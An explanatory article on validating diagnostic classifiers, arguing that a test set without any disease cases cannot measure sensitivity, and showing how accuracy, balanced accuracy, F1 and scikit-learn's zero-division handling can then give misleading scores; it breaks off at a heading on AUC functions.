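# Why an external test set that lacks the target disease cannot validate a diagnostic classifier

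## What external validation of a diagnostic classifier is meant to show

A diagnostic classifier is a rule, now usually a computer program, that uses information about a person to classify them as probably having or probably not having a particular disease, called the target disease. The information may be a scan, a blood result or a doctor's answers to a few questions. Classifiers range from equations short enough to work out on paper to neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. A person who has the target disease is called a case, and a person who does not is called a non-case.

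Before a hospital relies on a classifier, someone has to find out how often it is right. Researchers do this by running it on people whose true condition they can establish and counting the errors. The test is an external validation if those people come from a different place or period than the people whose data were used to build the classifier. How much a good result shows depends on who was tested, though many readers treat it as the best evidence that a classifier works.

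### From one patient to a table of 894

Suppose a doctor finds a mass on one of a woman's ovaries. The ADNEX model uses clinical and ultrasound information, such as her age and the size of the mass, to estimate the risk that the mass is malignant. Clinicians commonly act on a risk of 10% or more, according to *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models* (2025). This 10% is the threshold, the score at which a result starts to count as positive. If the model gives her a score of 23%, her result is positive, and her surgeon plans an extensive cancer operation instead of a conservative one.

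A pathologist then examines the tissue that the surgeon removed. This examination is the reference standard, the best available method for deciding who has the disease, and it determines whether the classifier was right about her. Some women never have an operation, so researchers need another standard for them. *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer in patients managed surgically or conservatively* (2020) used clinical and ultrasound follow-up at about 12 months.

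A positive result is a true positive if the pathologist finds cancer and a false positive if the tissue is benign. A negative result is a false negative if the woman has cancer and a true negative if she does not. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts of these four outcomes for 894 women who joined a study between 2015 and 2019, some years after the 5,909 patients whose data were used to build ADNEX.

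| | Malignant (cases) | Benign (non-cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 10% or more (positive) | 414 true positives (TP) | 164 false positives (FP) | 578 |
| Score below 10% (negative) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 296 true negatives (TN) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

All the basic measures except the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) can be calculated directly from this two-by-two table. Calculating the AUC requires the classifier's scores.

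| Measure | Meaning | Formula | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The share of cases that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% |
| Specificity | The share of non-cases that the classifier clears | TN / (TN + FP) | 64% |
| Positive predictive value | The share of people with a positive result who are cases | TP / (TP + FP) | 72% |
| Negative predictive value | The share of people with a negative result who are non-cases | TN / (TN + FN) | 94% |
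| Accuracy | The share of all results that are right | (TP + TN) / all | 79% |
| Prevalence | The share of all the people who are cases | (TP + FN) / all | 49% |
| AUC | The probability that a random case gets a higher score than a random non-case | Case/non-case pairs in which the case scores higher / (cases × non-cases) | 0.91 |

Sensitivity is calculated only from the 434 women with cancer and specificity only from the 460 without it, so adding women to one group does not change the measure calculated from the other. Accuracy and the predictive values depend on both groups, so they change with prevalence even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Nearly half of these women had cancer. Among 1,000 women in a clinic where only 10% had cancer, a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 95 of the 100 with cancer and about 321 of the 900 without it. Its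 positive predictive value would be 23% and its accuracy 67%. Classifying every woman as healthy would give a higher accuracy, 90%, but detect no cancers.

The AUC compares every case with every non-case, here 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs, and the woman with cancer had the higher score in about 91% of them. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and an AUC of 1 means every case scored higher than every non-case.

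Choosing the threshold is a medical decision. At 10%, doctors accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a woman who has cancer. Clinicians from different countries, asked for a reasonable range, settled on 5% to 40%. A lower threshold flags more cases and also more non-cases, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The AUC doesn't change with the threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. It also doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between estimated risks and observed frequencies. ADNEX was miscalibrated for these 894 women. Its risks were too low, and 23% more of the women had cancer than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the risks without changing their order, sensitivity at the 10% threshold rose from 95% to 98% and specificity fell from 64% to 42%, while the AUC stayed at 0.91. They accept sensitivity and specificity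 in a research report only when both are given.

### Internal and external validation

A model nearly always performs better on the data used to build it than on other data. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, showed this using data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. They built models to predict death within 28 days from 14 predictors, ten of which were pure noise, and varied the number of patients from 200 to 10,000. A model built on all the patients had an AUC of 0.815. Models built on small samples and tested on the same samples had AUCs anywhere from 0.7 to just under 1. This happens because of overfitting, in which a model built on few patients fits chance patterns in the sample as if they were signs of disease.

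Internal validation corrects for this by estimating how the model would do on new people from the same population that supplied the development data. Researchers either hold some patients back or repeatedly resample the whole set. The correction can be sizeable. It lowered the AUC of a model for muscle injuries in elite footballers from 0.64 to 0.59.

Internal validation cannot expose a quirk that runs through the entire dataset. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe a neural network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays. Its developers split their patients at random, and the network reached an AUC of 0.78 on the held-out part. Researchers then compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, and the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the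 patients on hospital details such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, it dropped to 0.52. Much of the network's apparent skill had come from the circumstances in which that hospital system X-rays people with broken hips. A random split leaves those circumstances the same in both parts, so relying on them raised the network's test score.

In external validation, researchers run the finished model, exactly as its developers specified it, on data that had no role in its development. They do not refit the model to the new data, a point Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) stress in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*. The new patients may come from the same hospital at a later date or from a different hospital.

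Classifiers often do worse on such patients, though the drop can be in sensitivity or in specificity. In the meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (2026), pooled sensitivity was 0.94 across 14 studies with internal test sets and 0.85 across 16 with external ones, while specificity was 0.91 and 0.92. The sensitivity gap is only suggestive, because the two groups contain different classifiers and their confidence intervals overlap a little. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) describes a single fracture classifier whose sensitivity stayed at about 85% on a new group of older trauma patients, while its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2025) cites a review in which almost a quarter of deep learning studies with an external test reported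 a performance loss of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties*, Ghimire, Chari and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,063 studies and found a pooled AUC of 0.86, which was the same when they kept only the 241 studies with an external or later-period test. This is weak evidence that neurosurgical models perform as well in new settings, because the pool mixes hundreds of models for different tasks, and the AUC expected in a new setting ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. Collins and colleagues also suspect that researchers and journals mostly publish the external validations that turn out well. Most of the neurosurgical studies (58%) had only internal validation or none.

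### Outside data from the right people

Calling a validation "external" means only that its data came from somewhere other than the development data. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) argues that a validation should estimate how well a model performs in its intended population and setting. The population is the group of people, such as adults with chest pain, and the setting is the place in care, such as an emergency department. Together with the time at which the prediction is due, these make up what regulators and developers might record as the intended-use population.

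Their example is T-MACS, a model that estimates the probability of a heart attack in people who come to an emergency department with chest pain. Its developers built it on data from one Manchester hospital and tested it in others in the city. That is the right test for using the model in Manchester, but a London hospital would need a new test of the same model because its patients differ. Other researchers have tested T-MACS in Australia and New Zealand, and their results would be very valuable to a hospital in Sydney but offer little evidence to one in Britain.

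Researchers should therefore first name the population and setting, then look for data that match. But Riley and colleagues write that most external validations use data that already exist or are easy to collect locally. For example, UK Biobank, a large British research database, recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so a good result there doesn't show how well a model works in anyone younger or older. Sperrin and colleagues point to a review of COVID-19 models in which 35 external validations were at high risk of bias because of the participants or data the researchers had chosen. They argue that such tests can mislead, which is worse than being uninformative.

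*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) uses a hypothetical example to show how much a poor choice of patients can mislead. A family doctor wants a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have one. One research team evaluated the test on 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 people from its orthopaedic clinic, and found sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. On those figures, a positive result in the doctor's practice means a 78% chance of infection. Another team evaluated the same test in the general population and found sensitivity of 72% and specificity of 92%, which lowers the chance to 50%. Orthopaedic patients are easier to tell apart from people with a serious throat infection than the doctor's uninfected patients are, because the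 doctor's patients all have sore throats.

When the right data do not exist, Sperrin and colleagues recommend stating the difference between the people in the test and the people in the clinic, which they call a validation gap, and reweighting the results to close it where possible. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) applies the idea to individual patients. Its framework sorts the people in an external dataset into subgroups by their similarity to the development data, and how the results are interpreted depends on whether the model will be used in its original population or in the new one.

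On the targeted view, careful internal validation may be enough if the development data are plentiful and already represent the intended population. Collins and colleagues go further and criticize journals that refuse to publish a new model without an external test, because this requirement encourages researchers to use any small or unrepresentative dataset that carries the right label.

### Why no validation is final

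Even a well-chosen test has limits. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue that nobody can declare a prediction model valid once and for all.

Patients vary from place to place, and a model's performance can vary with them. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model separated cases from non-cases better at the cancer centres. A model that predicts death from COVID-19 had an average AUC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients, but its AUC in a new group would likely fall between 0.63 and 0.87.

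Measurements also vary, including the reference standard. When seven expert radiologists checked the same 100 chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, all seven agreed on only 52. A classifier's score against such a standard depends partly on which radiologist labeled the X-rays.

Finally, patients and medicine change over time. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of death after heart surgery. At the start of a study of British and Irish operations that began in 2001, its average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. Its AUC showed no steady decline over those years, so checking the AUC alone would not have revealed the growing overestimate of risk.

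In *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*, Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024) reached that conclusion from a registry of 469 cardiovascular models with 1,603 external validations between them. Van Calster and his co-authors see the lack of any validated model as a reason for more tests, in more places and repeated over time, rather than a reason to stop testing. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* (2024) pools 47 studies of the ADNEX model, covering 17,007 tumours. Each study tests the model on one group of patients at one time, so a reader can say only that the model is "valid for" such patients.

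Suppose a team obtains recent records from a hospital in another country that uses a different make of scanner, and runs the classifier unaltered on 2,000 patients. The test is external in the ordinary sense of the word, but none of the patients has the target disease. The team can still count false alarms and report an accuracy, perhaps a very high one. It cannot measure sensitivity, which is the proportion of patients with the disease that the classifier detects. In the pooled fracture studies, sensitivity was the measure on which the external results were worse.

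## What can and cannot be calculated from a test set with no cases

A team that tests a classifier on 2,000 patients, none of whom has the target disease, can fill in only half of its two-by-two table. If the classifier flags 100 patients, all 100 are false positives, the other 1,900 are true negatives, and the column for cases contains two zeros. Accuracy and specificity are both 1,900 out of 2,000, or 95%, and they are equal on every test set without cases.

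### Accuracy turns into specificity

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, with the shares of cases and non-cases in the test set as weights:

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

Sensitivity × prevalence is the share of people in the test set who are cases and test positive. Specificity × (1 − prevalence) is the share who are non-cases and test negative. These two shares add up to the accuracy. For the 894 women with ovarian masses, the sum is 0.954 × 0.485 + 0.643 × 0.515 = 0.79, which matches the accuracy found by counting correct results.

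When prevalence is zero, the sensitivity term disappears from the formula for accuracy, so accuracy equals specificity. A claim of "95% accuracy in an external cohort" then means only that the classifier raised a false alarm for 5% of people without the disease.

Sensitivity affects accuracy less as cases become rarer. At a prevalence of 1%, a classifier that misses every case loses only one percentage point of accuracy. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues warn in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* that accuracy can look artificially high when one group greatly outnumbers the other. A team with 20 cases among its 2,000 patients can still calculate a rough sensitivity separately from those 20, but a team with no cases cannot calculate sensitivity at all.

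### Why no statistical method can recover sensitivity

A better statistical method would not help, because sensitivity does not affect the probability of the results. Suppose the classifier flags each case with probability Se and clears each non-case with probability Sp, independently from person to person. With m cases and n non-cases, the probability of a particular set of counts is

P = [C(m, TP) × Se^TP × (1 − Se)^FN] × [C(n, TN) × Sp^TN × (1 − Sp)^FP]

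where C(m, TP) is the number of ways to choose TP people out of m. The left-hand bracket covers the cases and the right-hand bracket covers the non-cases. If m is zero, TP and FN are both zero too. There is one way to choose nobody from nobody, and anything to the power of zero counts as 1 here, so the left-hand bracket equals 1 for every possible value of Se. Only the right-hand bracket remains, and it does not contain Se.

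Statisticians estimate an unknown quantity by comparing how probable the observed data would be under each of its possible values. Here the data are equally probable for every sensitivity from 0 to 100%. If two classifiers both have a specificity of 95%, but one detects every case and the other detects none, they are equally likely to produce 100 false positives among the 2,000 patients. The results therefore give no reason to change an earlier opinion about the sensitivity, and a confidence interval for the sensitivity has to run from 0 to 100%.

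Adding non-cases makes only the specificity estimate more precise. At a specificity of 95%, the margin of error is about ±1.4 percentage points with 1,000 non-cases and about ±0.14 with 100,000. The interval for sensitivity still runs from 0 to 100%.

The same holds if the team keeps the classifier's raw scores instead of reducing them to positive and negative. The team can use the scores of 2,000 non-cases to find the threshold that would flag only 5% of such people, but cannot tell whether a person with the disease would score above it.

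### Three classifiers in two populations

Suppose someone uses an external test set with no cases to choose among three made-up classifiers for a clinic. A is a good classifier, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. B rarely flags anyone, and has a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 98%. C outputs "no disease" for everyone, regardless of the data. The test set contains 1,000 people without the disease. The clinic sees 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease.

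| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Specificity | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Accuracy on 1,000 non-cases | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Cases detected in the clinic | 180 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Non-cases cleared in the clinic | 760 of 800 | 784 of 800 | 800 of 800 |
| Accuracy in the clinic | 94.0% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| Cases missed in the clinic | 20 | 180 | 200 |

C ranks first and A last on the test set, but the order is reversed in the clinic's results. No classifier can beat C on a test set with no cases, because C never raises a false alarm.

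The same thing happens when a team uses such a set to choose a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false positives and cannot add missed cases, because the set contains no cases. Accuracy therefore keeps improving until the threshold is above the highest score in the set, at which point A behaves much like C.

How far the order reverses depends on the prevalence in the clinic. A overtakes B in accuracy once more than 3.6% of patients have the disease, and overtakes C at 5.3%. B overtakes C only at 16.7%. In a screening programme where 1% of people have the disease, the accuracies would be 95.0% for A, 97.1% for B and 99.0% for C, the same misleading order as with no cases. A team that added a realistically small number of cases and still ranked classifiers by accuracy would choose C. The added cases help only if the team reports sensitivity separately.

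### The other measures

Besides accuracy, a typical validation report includes the figures in the next table, calculated here with TP and FN set to zero. Where a formula divides zero by zero, the result is undefined, although some programs print a number anyway.

| Measure | Calculation with no cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0 / 0 | Undefined |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Valid for the non-cases in the set |
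| Accuracy | TN / (TN + FP) | Equal to specificity |
| Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) | Needs sensitivity | Undefined |
| AUC | 0 / (0 × non-cases) | Undefined |
| Positive predictive value | 0 / FP | Zero, or undefined if the classifier flagged nobody |
| Negative predictive value | TN / TN | 100%, unless the classifier flagged everybody |
| F1 (a combination of sensitivity and positive predictive value) | 0 / FP | Zero, or undefined if the classifier flagged nobody |
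| Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between results and true conditions) | 0 / 0 | Undefined |
| Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome, with 0 as the best score) | Average of risk² | Better the lower the predicted risks |
| Log loss (a similar score that punishes confident errors more heavily) | Average of −ln(1 − risk) | Better the lower the predicted risks |
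| Observed/expected ratio (the number of cases divided by the number the model predicted) | 0 / sum of predicted risks | Zero |
| Net benefit at risk threshold t | −(FP / all) × t / (1 − t) | Zero at best |

The AUC cannot be calculated from a test set with no cases, because it is computed from pairs of one case and one non-case. The ovarian study had 434 × 460 = 199,640 such pairs, while the team with 2,000 non-cases and no cases has none.

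A, B and C would all have a negative predictive value of 100%, as would a coin toss, because nobody in the set had the disease. This measure is the most likely to mislead a reader, since "every negative result was correct" sounds like a strong assurance of safety. A's positive predictive value is zero on this set, even though 82% of its positive results would be right in the clinic.

#### Scores for predicted risks

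When nobody in a test set has the disease, a model that predicts low risks gets a good Brier score. Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients, of whom 2,716 (7%) died. The Brier score is calculated the same way for deaths as for diagnoses. The model had an AUC of 0.81 and a Brier score of 0.059. Giving every patient a 7% risk would have scored 0.065, so the model did somewhat better than the death rate alone.

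Suppose someone tested only the 35,926 survivors. Giving everyone a 7% risk would produce a Brier score of 0.0049, about a twelfth of what the real model scored on the whole group. Giving everyone a 1% risk would score 0.0001, and giving everyone a risk of zero would score a perfect 0. The Brier score is working as intended, because it rewards risks that match how often the outcome occurs, and none of the survivors died.

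Log loss is infinite if a model gives a risk of exactly zero to a patient who has the disease. In a test set with no cases, this can never happen, so log loss never penalizes a prediction of zero.

#### Calibration

The heart attack model predicted almost the right number of deaths, with an observed/expected ratio of 1.01, where 1 is ideal. On the survivors alone, the ratio would be zero for this or any other model that gave at least one patient a risk above zero, whether the average predicted risk was 2% or 60%. Riley and colleagues also report a calibration slope of 0.72 for their model. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme. Estimating the slope requires fitting a curve to data that include both outcomes, so a team with only one outcome cannot estimate it.

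The meaning of an observed-to-expected ratio of zero depends on how the team found its patients. If the team tested everyone who came to a clinic over a year and none had the disease, the model overestimated the risk at that clinic. If the team recruited healthy volunteers, the ratio is zero because of that choice.

#### Net benefit

Net benefit counts true positives and subtracts a penalty for false positives:

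net benefit = TP / all − (FP / all) × t / (1 − t)

The penalty depends on t, the risk at which doctors would act. At a threshold of 10%, t / (1 − t) is one ninth, which matches the earlier judgement that up to nine unnecessary operations are acceptable for each one on a woman with cancer. Riley and colleagues compare a model's net benefit with that of treating everyone and that of treating no one. Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero.

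With no cases, only the penalty for false positives remains in the net benefit formula. At the 10% threshold, net benefit on the 1,000 non-cases is −0.0056 for A, −0.0022 for B and zero for C. The best policy is to test nobody, which is correct for a group in which nobody has the disease. In the clinic with 200 cases, net benefit is 0.176 for A, 0.018 for B and still zero for C, while treating all 1,000 patients would give 0.111. Riley and colleagues found a positive net benefit for the heart attack model at every threshold below 0.44. Without the patients who died, its net benefit could not have been above zero at any threshold.

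#### The range that remains

Cabitza and colleagues recommend taking sensitivity and specificity from a representative test set and using them to calculate accuracy and net benefit at several plausible prevalences. This works well when researchers have both numbers. With a specificity of 95% and no estimate of sensitivity, accuracy at 20% prevalence could be anywhere from 76%, if the classifier misses every case, to 96%, if it detects them all. Positive predictive value could be anywhere from 0 to 83%, and negative predictive value from 79% to 100%. At 79%, a patient with a negative result would be slightly less likely to be healthy than before the test, when the probability was 80%.

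### Combining external specificity with internal sensitivity

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% in an internal test and a specificity of 95% in an external test with no cases. Combining the two figures as evidence of a good classifier assumes that it detects the same share of cases in the new place as in the old one, which is what external validation is supposed to check.

Sensitivity and specificity may change with how common a disease is. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a disease that doctors define by a cut-off on a continuous measurement, such as diabetes and blood glucose. Each person had a true value, which the test measured with some error. When the researchers lowered the population's average value so that fewer people had the disease, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, each varying by about 30% over the range they tried. When the disease was rare, a larger share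 of the people who had it were only just over the cut-off, where a small error was enough to produce a negative result. Fewer of the healthy people were close to the cut-off, so false positives became less common.

A high specificity at a new site is ambiguous, because moving a classifier to a place with less disease can raise its specificity and lower its sensitivity at the same time.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how well separated the cases and non-cases are. In a second simulation, Usher-Smith and colleagues split the population into two well-separated groups, as can happen when researchers take cases from a hospital and non-cases from the community. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the first simulation at the same prevalence. Suppose a developer's internal test resembled the separated groups and the new clinic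 resembles the first simulation. An external test without cases would show the four-point fall in specificity, which many people would accept, but not the 13-point fall in sensitivity.

Simulations show what can happen but not how often it does. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of real tests, about a third of which showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. At that rate, moving a test from a hospital where 30% of patients have the disease to a practice where 10% do would raise its specificity by 2 to 10 points without any improvement in the test. The other two thirds of the meta-analyses showed no significant link, so sensitivity may well stay the same at a new site, but a test set with no cases cannot show whether it does.

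Changes in equipment can do the same. Suppose a new scanner produces slightly darker images, which lowers every patient's score. The table below assumes that the scores of cases and non-cases follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and that the developers set the threshold for 95% specificity and 90% sensitivity. The drop in scores is in standard deviations.

| Drop in every score | Specificity | False alarms per 1,000 non-cases | Sensitivity | Cases missed out of 200 |
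|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 50 | 90% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 98.4% | 16 | 78% | 43 |
| 1.0 | 99.6% | 4 | 61% | 78 |
| 1.5 | 99.9% | 1 | 41% | 117 |

A team with only non-cases would see false alarms fall from 50 to 1 and might conclude that the classifier works even better at the new hospital, where it now misses more than half of the cases. If the scores had drifted upwards instead, the increase in false alarms would have warned the team. In a test set without cases, a drift that causes missed cases therefore looks like an improvement. Even a team that had cases could not detect the drift from the AUC, which stays at 0.98 in every row because the order of the patients does not change.

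Cabitza and colleagues suggest treating results without proper external validation as upper bounds. By that rule, the new hospital should expect a sensitivity of at most the developer's 90%. This is a sensible default but not a strict limit, because sensitivity can be higher where patients have more advanced disease.

Checking that the dataset is complete won't reveal the problem either. According to Riley and colleagues, a validation dataset must contain at least the information needed to run the model and an observed outcome to compare with each prediction. A test set with no cases meets this requirement because every patient has a recorded outcome, even though that outcome is the same for all of them. It doesn't meet another requirement in the same article, that the data represent the population and setting in which people will use the model.

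### Test sets made up only of cases

The opposite fault is a test set in which everybody has the disease. Prevalence is then 100%, so the specificity term drops out of the accuracy formula and accuracy equals sensitivity. On 1,000 cases, A would score 90% and B 10%, and a program that always answers "disease" would score 100%. Positive predictive value is 100% for any classifier that flags anyone. The AUC is again undefined because there are no pairs of diseased and healthy people to compare. Adding more cases cannot show how many healthy people the classifier would send for a biopsy.

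*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that comes close to this. A Microsoft team built it from 304 case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to evaluate AI systems and doctors. The test-taker starts with a few sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests at a virtual price and finally names a diagnosis. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a tumour. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, runs a language model as a panel of five imaginary doctors and got up to 85.5% of the cases right. Twenty-one practising doctors averaged 20% on the 56 most recent cases.

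The 304 patients were all published journal cases, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of them turned out to be healthy or to have a harmless condition. They therefore could not measure false positive rates, and they do not know whether the system's advantage extends to common conditions. In Microsoft's public announcement of the work, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) wrote that more common, everyday presentations needed further testing, but they did not mention false positives.

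The benchmark contains only cases for the question of whether a patient is seriously ill at all. A program that called every patient seriously ill would never be wrong, while a doctor who correctly reassures most patients in an ordinary week would get no credit for it. For any single disease, however, the patients with other diseases are non-cases, so a program that diagnoses a fungal infection in someone with cancer is marked wrong. But these non-cases all have another illness that was interesting enough to publish, so they provide little information about false alarms among people with a passing virus. The virtual prices discourage needless tests, but only in people who were ill.

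The limitation probably extends beyond Microsoft's benchmark. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two other benchmarks, with 1,113 and 1,762 cases, also draw on published case reports. Doctors write these reports after they know the diagnosis, and journals select them for their teaching or publication value.

According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), a paper published in *Science* in October 2026 also tests Microsoft's MAI-DxO on more typical cases from emergency departments. The system was right in 80% of those cases and doctors in 47%. Including more ordinary patients is an improvement, but a single accuracy figure combines false positives and false negatives, so it cannot show how often the system found a serious illness in someone who did not have one. Microsoft also plans a study with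 patients at a Boston hospital.

Wu and colleagues built their own benchmark from 9,302 emergency department visits for chest pain. They did not filter the visits by diagnosis, so the causes range from strained muscles and acid reflux to heart attacks and torn arteries. They tested ten AI models on 400 of the visits, of which 139 involved a condition that can kill within hours, and the models missed between 24% and 45% of these. A test set with no cases cannot provide this miss rate. One could also count false alarms among the other 261 visits, but Wu and colleagues report only an overall diagnostic score, the cost of tests, dangerous misses and the number of steps taken. None of these measures separately counts the patients with a harmless condition whom a model diagnosed with a dangerous one.

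## How software reports a score when one class is missing

Most teams compute these measures by passing two lists to a library function, one with the patients' true conditions and one with the classifier's outputs, and copying the number it returns. If the first list contains no cases, several measures require dividing by zero, and the function's developers had to choose how to handle that. Depending on the library and its version, the function may stop with an error, return "nan" ("not a number", a marker for an undefined value) or return an ordinary-looking number.

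### Balanced accuracy becomes specificity

scikit-learn is a free and widely used Python library for machine learning. Its documentation page scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.balanced_accuracy_score* defines balanced accuracy as the average of the recall on each class. Recall is the share of a class that the classifier labels correctly, so it equals sensitivity for the cases and specificity for the non-cases. Teams often choose balanced accuracy because it exposes a classifier that ignores a rare disease. In the earlier clinic example, classifier C, which never flags anyone, has an accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

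This protection disappears when there are no cases. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 2,000 non-cases. The source code of scikit-learn then works as follows:

1. The function builds a table with a row for each true class and a column for each output. The row for non-cases contains 1,900 and 100, and the row for cases contains two zeros.
2. It divides the number of correct outputs in each row by the row's total. This gives 1,900 / 2,000 = 0.95 for the non-cases and 0 / 0 = nan for the cases.
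3. It prints the warning "y_pred contains classes not in y_true" and deletes the nan.
4. It averages the remaining values. Only one remains, so the result is 0.95.

The function has returned the specificity under another name. With the sensitivity unknown, the true balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%.

The warning mentions "y_pred", the list of the classifier's outputs, so readers can easily think the classifier is at fault when the problem is in the test data. They may also start to ignore the warning if they see it often. A training program that scores one patient at a time triggers it whenever the classifier is wrong, because a single patient belongs to only one class.

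The worst classifier, one that flags nobody, doesn't trigger this warning. The function collects the class names from both lists, and "disease" is in neither of them. The table then has one row and one column, there is no nan to delete, and the score is 1.00. The three classifiers from the earlier example would therefore rank in the same misleading order as on accuracy, with C first, although their balanced accuracies in the clinic would be 0.925 (A), 0.54 (B) and 0.50 (C).

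An optional setting rescales balanced accuracy so that random guessing scores 0. When only one class is present, the code sets the score expected from guessing to 1 and then divides by 1 − 1. The result is infinite or nan, so it is unlikely to be published.

The computer scientist Fabrizio Sebastiani objected on the project's discussion forum that the definition does not cover an empty class, which can occur in many real applications. Some people would count the undefined recall as 1 and others would leave it out, which for the classifier above gives 0.975 and 0.95 respectively. Sebastiani proposed replacing balanced accuracy with a measure he calls K, which is equivalent to it when both classes are present and also has a value when one is empty. A maintainer invited him to take over a proposed code change that would improve how the library handles empty classes.

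Sebastiani is right that the definition is incomplete. But K would not help a team find out whether its classifier detects the disease, because no formula can calculate sensitivity from non-cases alone.

### A weighted F1 of 0.974

scikit-learn's *classification_report* documents a function that prints several measures for each class and then averages them. For the same 2,000 non-cases, its output to three decimal places is:

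| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.974 | 2,000 |
| Disease | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Accuracy | | | 0.950 | 2,000 |
| Macro average | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.487 | 2,000 |
| Weighted average | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.974 | 2,000 |

Support is the number of people who truly belong to a class. Precision is the share of people given a label who truly belong to that class, so in the "no disease" row it is the negative predictive value, which is 100% here. The macro average weights the classes equally, while the weighted average weights each class by its support. The disease class has a support of zero, so the weighted average is the same as the "no disease" row.

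F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here precision is 1 and recall is the specificity, s, so

weighted F1 = 2s / (1 + s)

The F1 for the disease-free class is higher than the specificity, unless the specificity is 0 or 1. At a specificity of 95% it is 0.974, and a coin toss, with a specificity of 50%, gets 0.667. A reader who sees "F1 = 0.97" in an abstract will probably assume that it describes how well the classifier finds the disease. The F1 for the disease, in the second row of the software's output, is zero.

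The documentation includes a small example of the same effect, in which all three people belong to class 1 and the classifier gets two of them right. Recall is 0.67 and the weighted F1 is 0.80, which matches the formula. The example also includes rows for classes 2 and 3, which have no members, so the macro F1 is only 0.27.

This function also takes its class names from the two lists, so if the classifier flags nobody, the "disease" row vanishes and every remaining score, including both averages, is 1.000. Passing the full list of classes through the "labels" setting restores the disease row, with a support of 0. The macro averages then fall to 0.500, while the weighted averages stay at 1.000. Passing two display names without the list of classes also helps, because the function stops with an error when it finds one class and two names.

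### The zero_division setting

The zero in the disease row's recall column is a placeholder. The test set has no disease cases, so calculating recall means dividing zero by zero, and scikit-learn inserts a value that the programmer can choose through the `zero_division` setting. The default, "warn", inserts 0 and prints a warning. The other options are 0 without a warning, 1, and nan, which scikit-learn added in version 1.3 and excludes from the averages.

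| zero_division | Recall for the disease (sensitivity) | Macro-average recall | Weighted-average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "warn" or 0 | 0.000 | 0.475 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.950 |
| nan | nan | 0.950 | 0.950 |

Macro-average recall is the same as balanced accuracy. Setting zero_division to 0 gives the value for a classifier that misses every case, 0.475, and setting it to 1 gives the value for one that detects every case, 0.975. The true value could lie anywhere from one to the other. With nan, the macro average is again the specificity.

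Setting zero_division to 1 can be reasonable, for example when a hospital checks a classifier every day and on some days no patient has the disease. On such a day, a classifier that clears everyone has made no mistakes, but with a setting of 0 it would get the same score as one that flags everyone. This reasoning depends on other days having cases, which would expose a classifier that never flags anyone. If the whole validation has no cases, setting zero_division to 1 and passing the full list of classes gives classifier C a report with 1.000 in every row, including the row for the disease.

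### What AUC functions return

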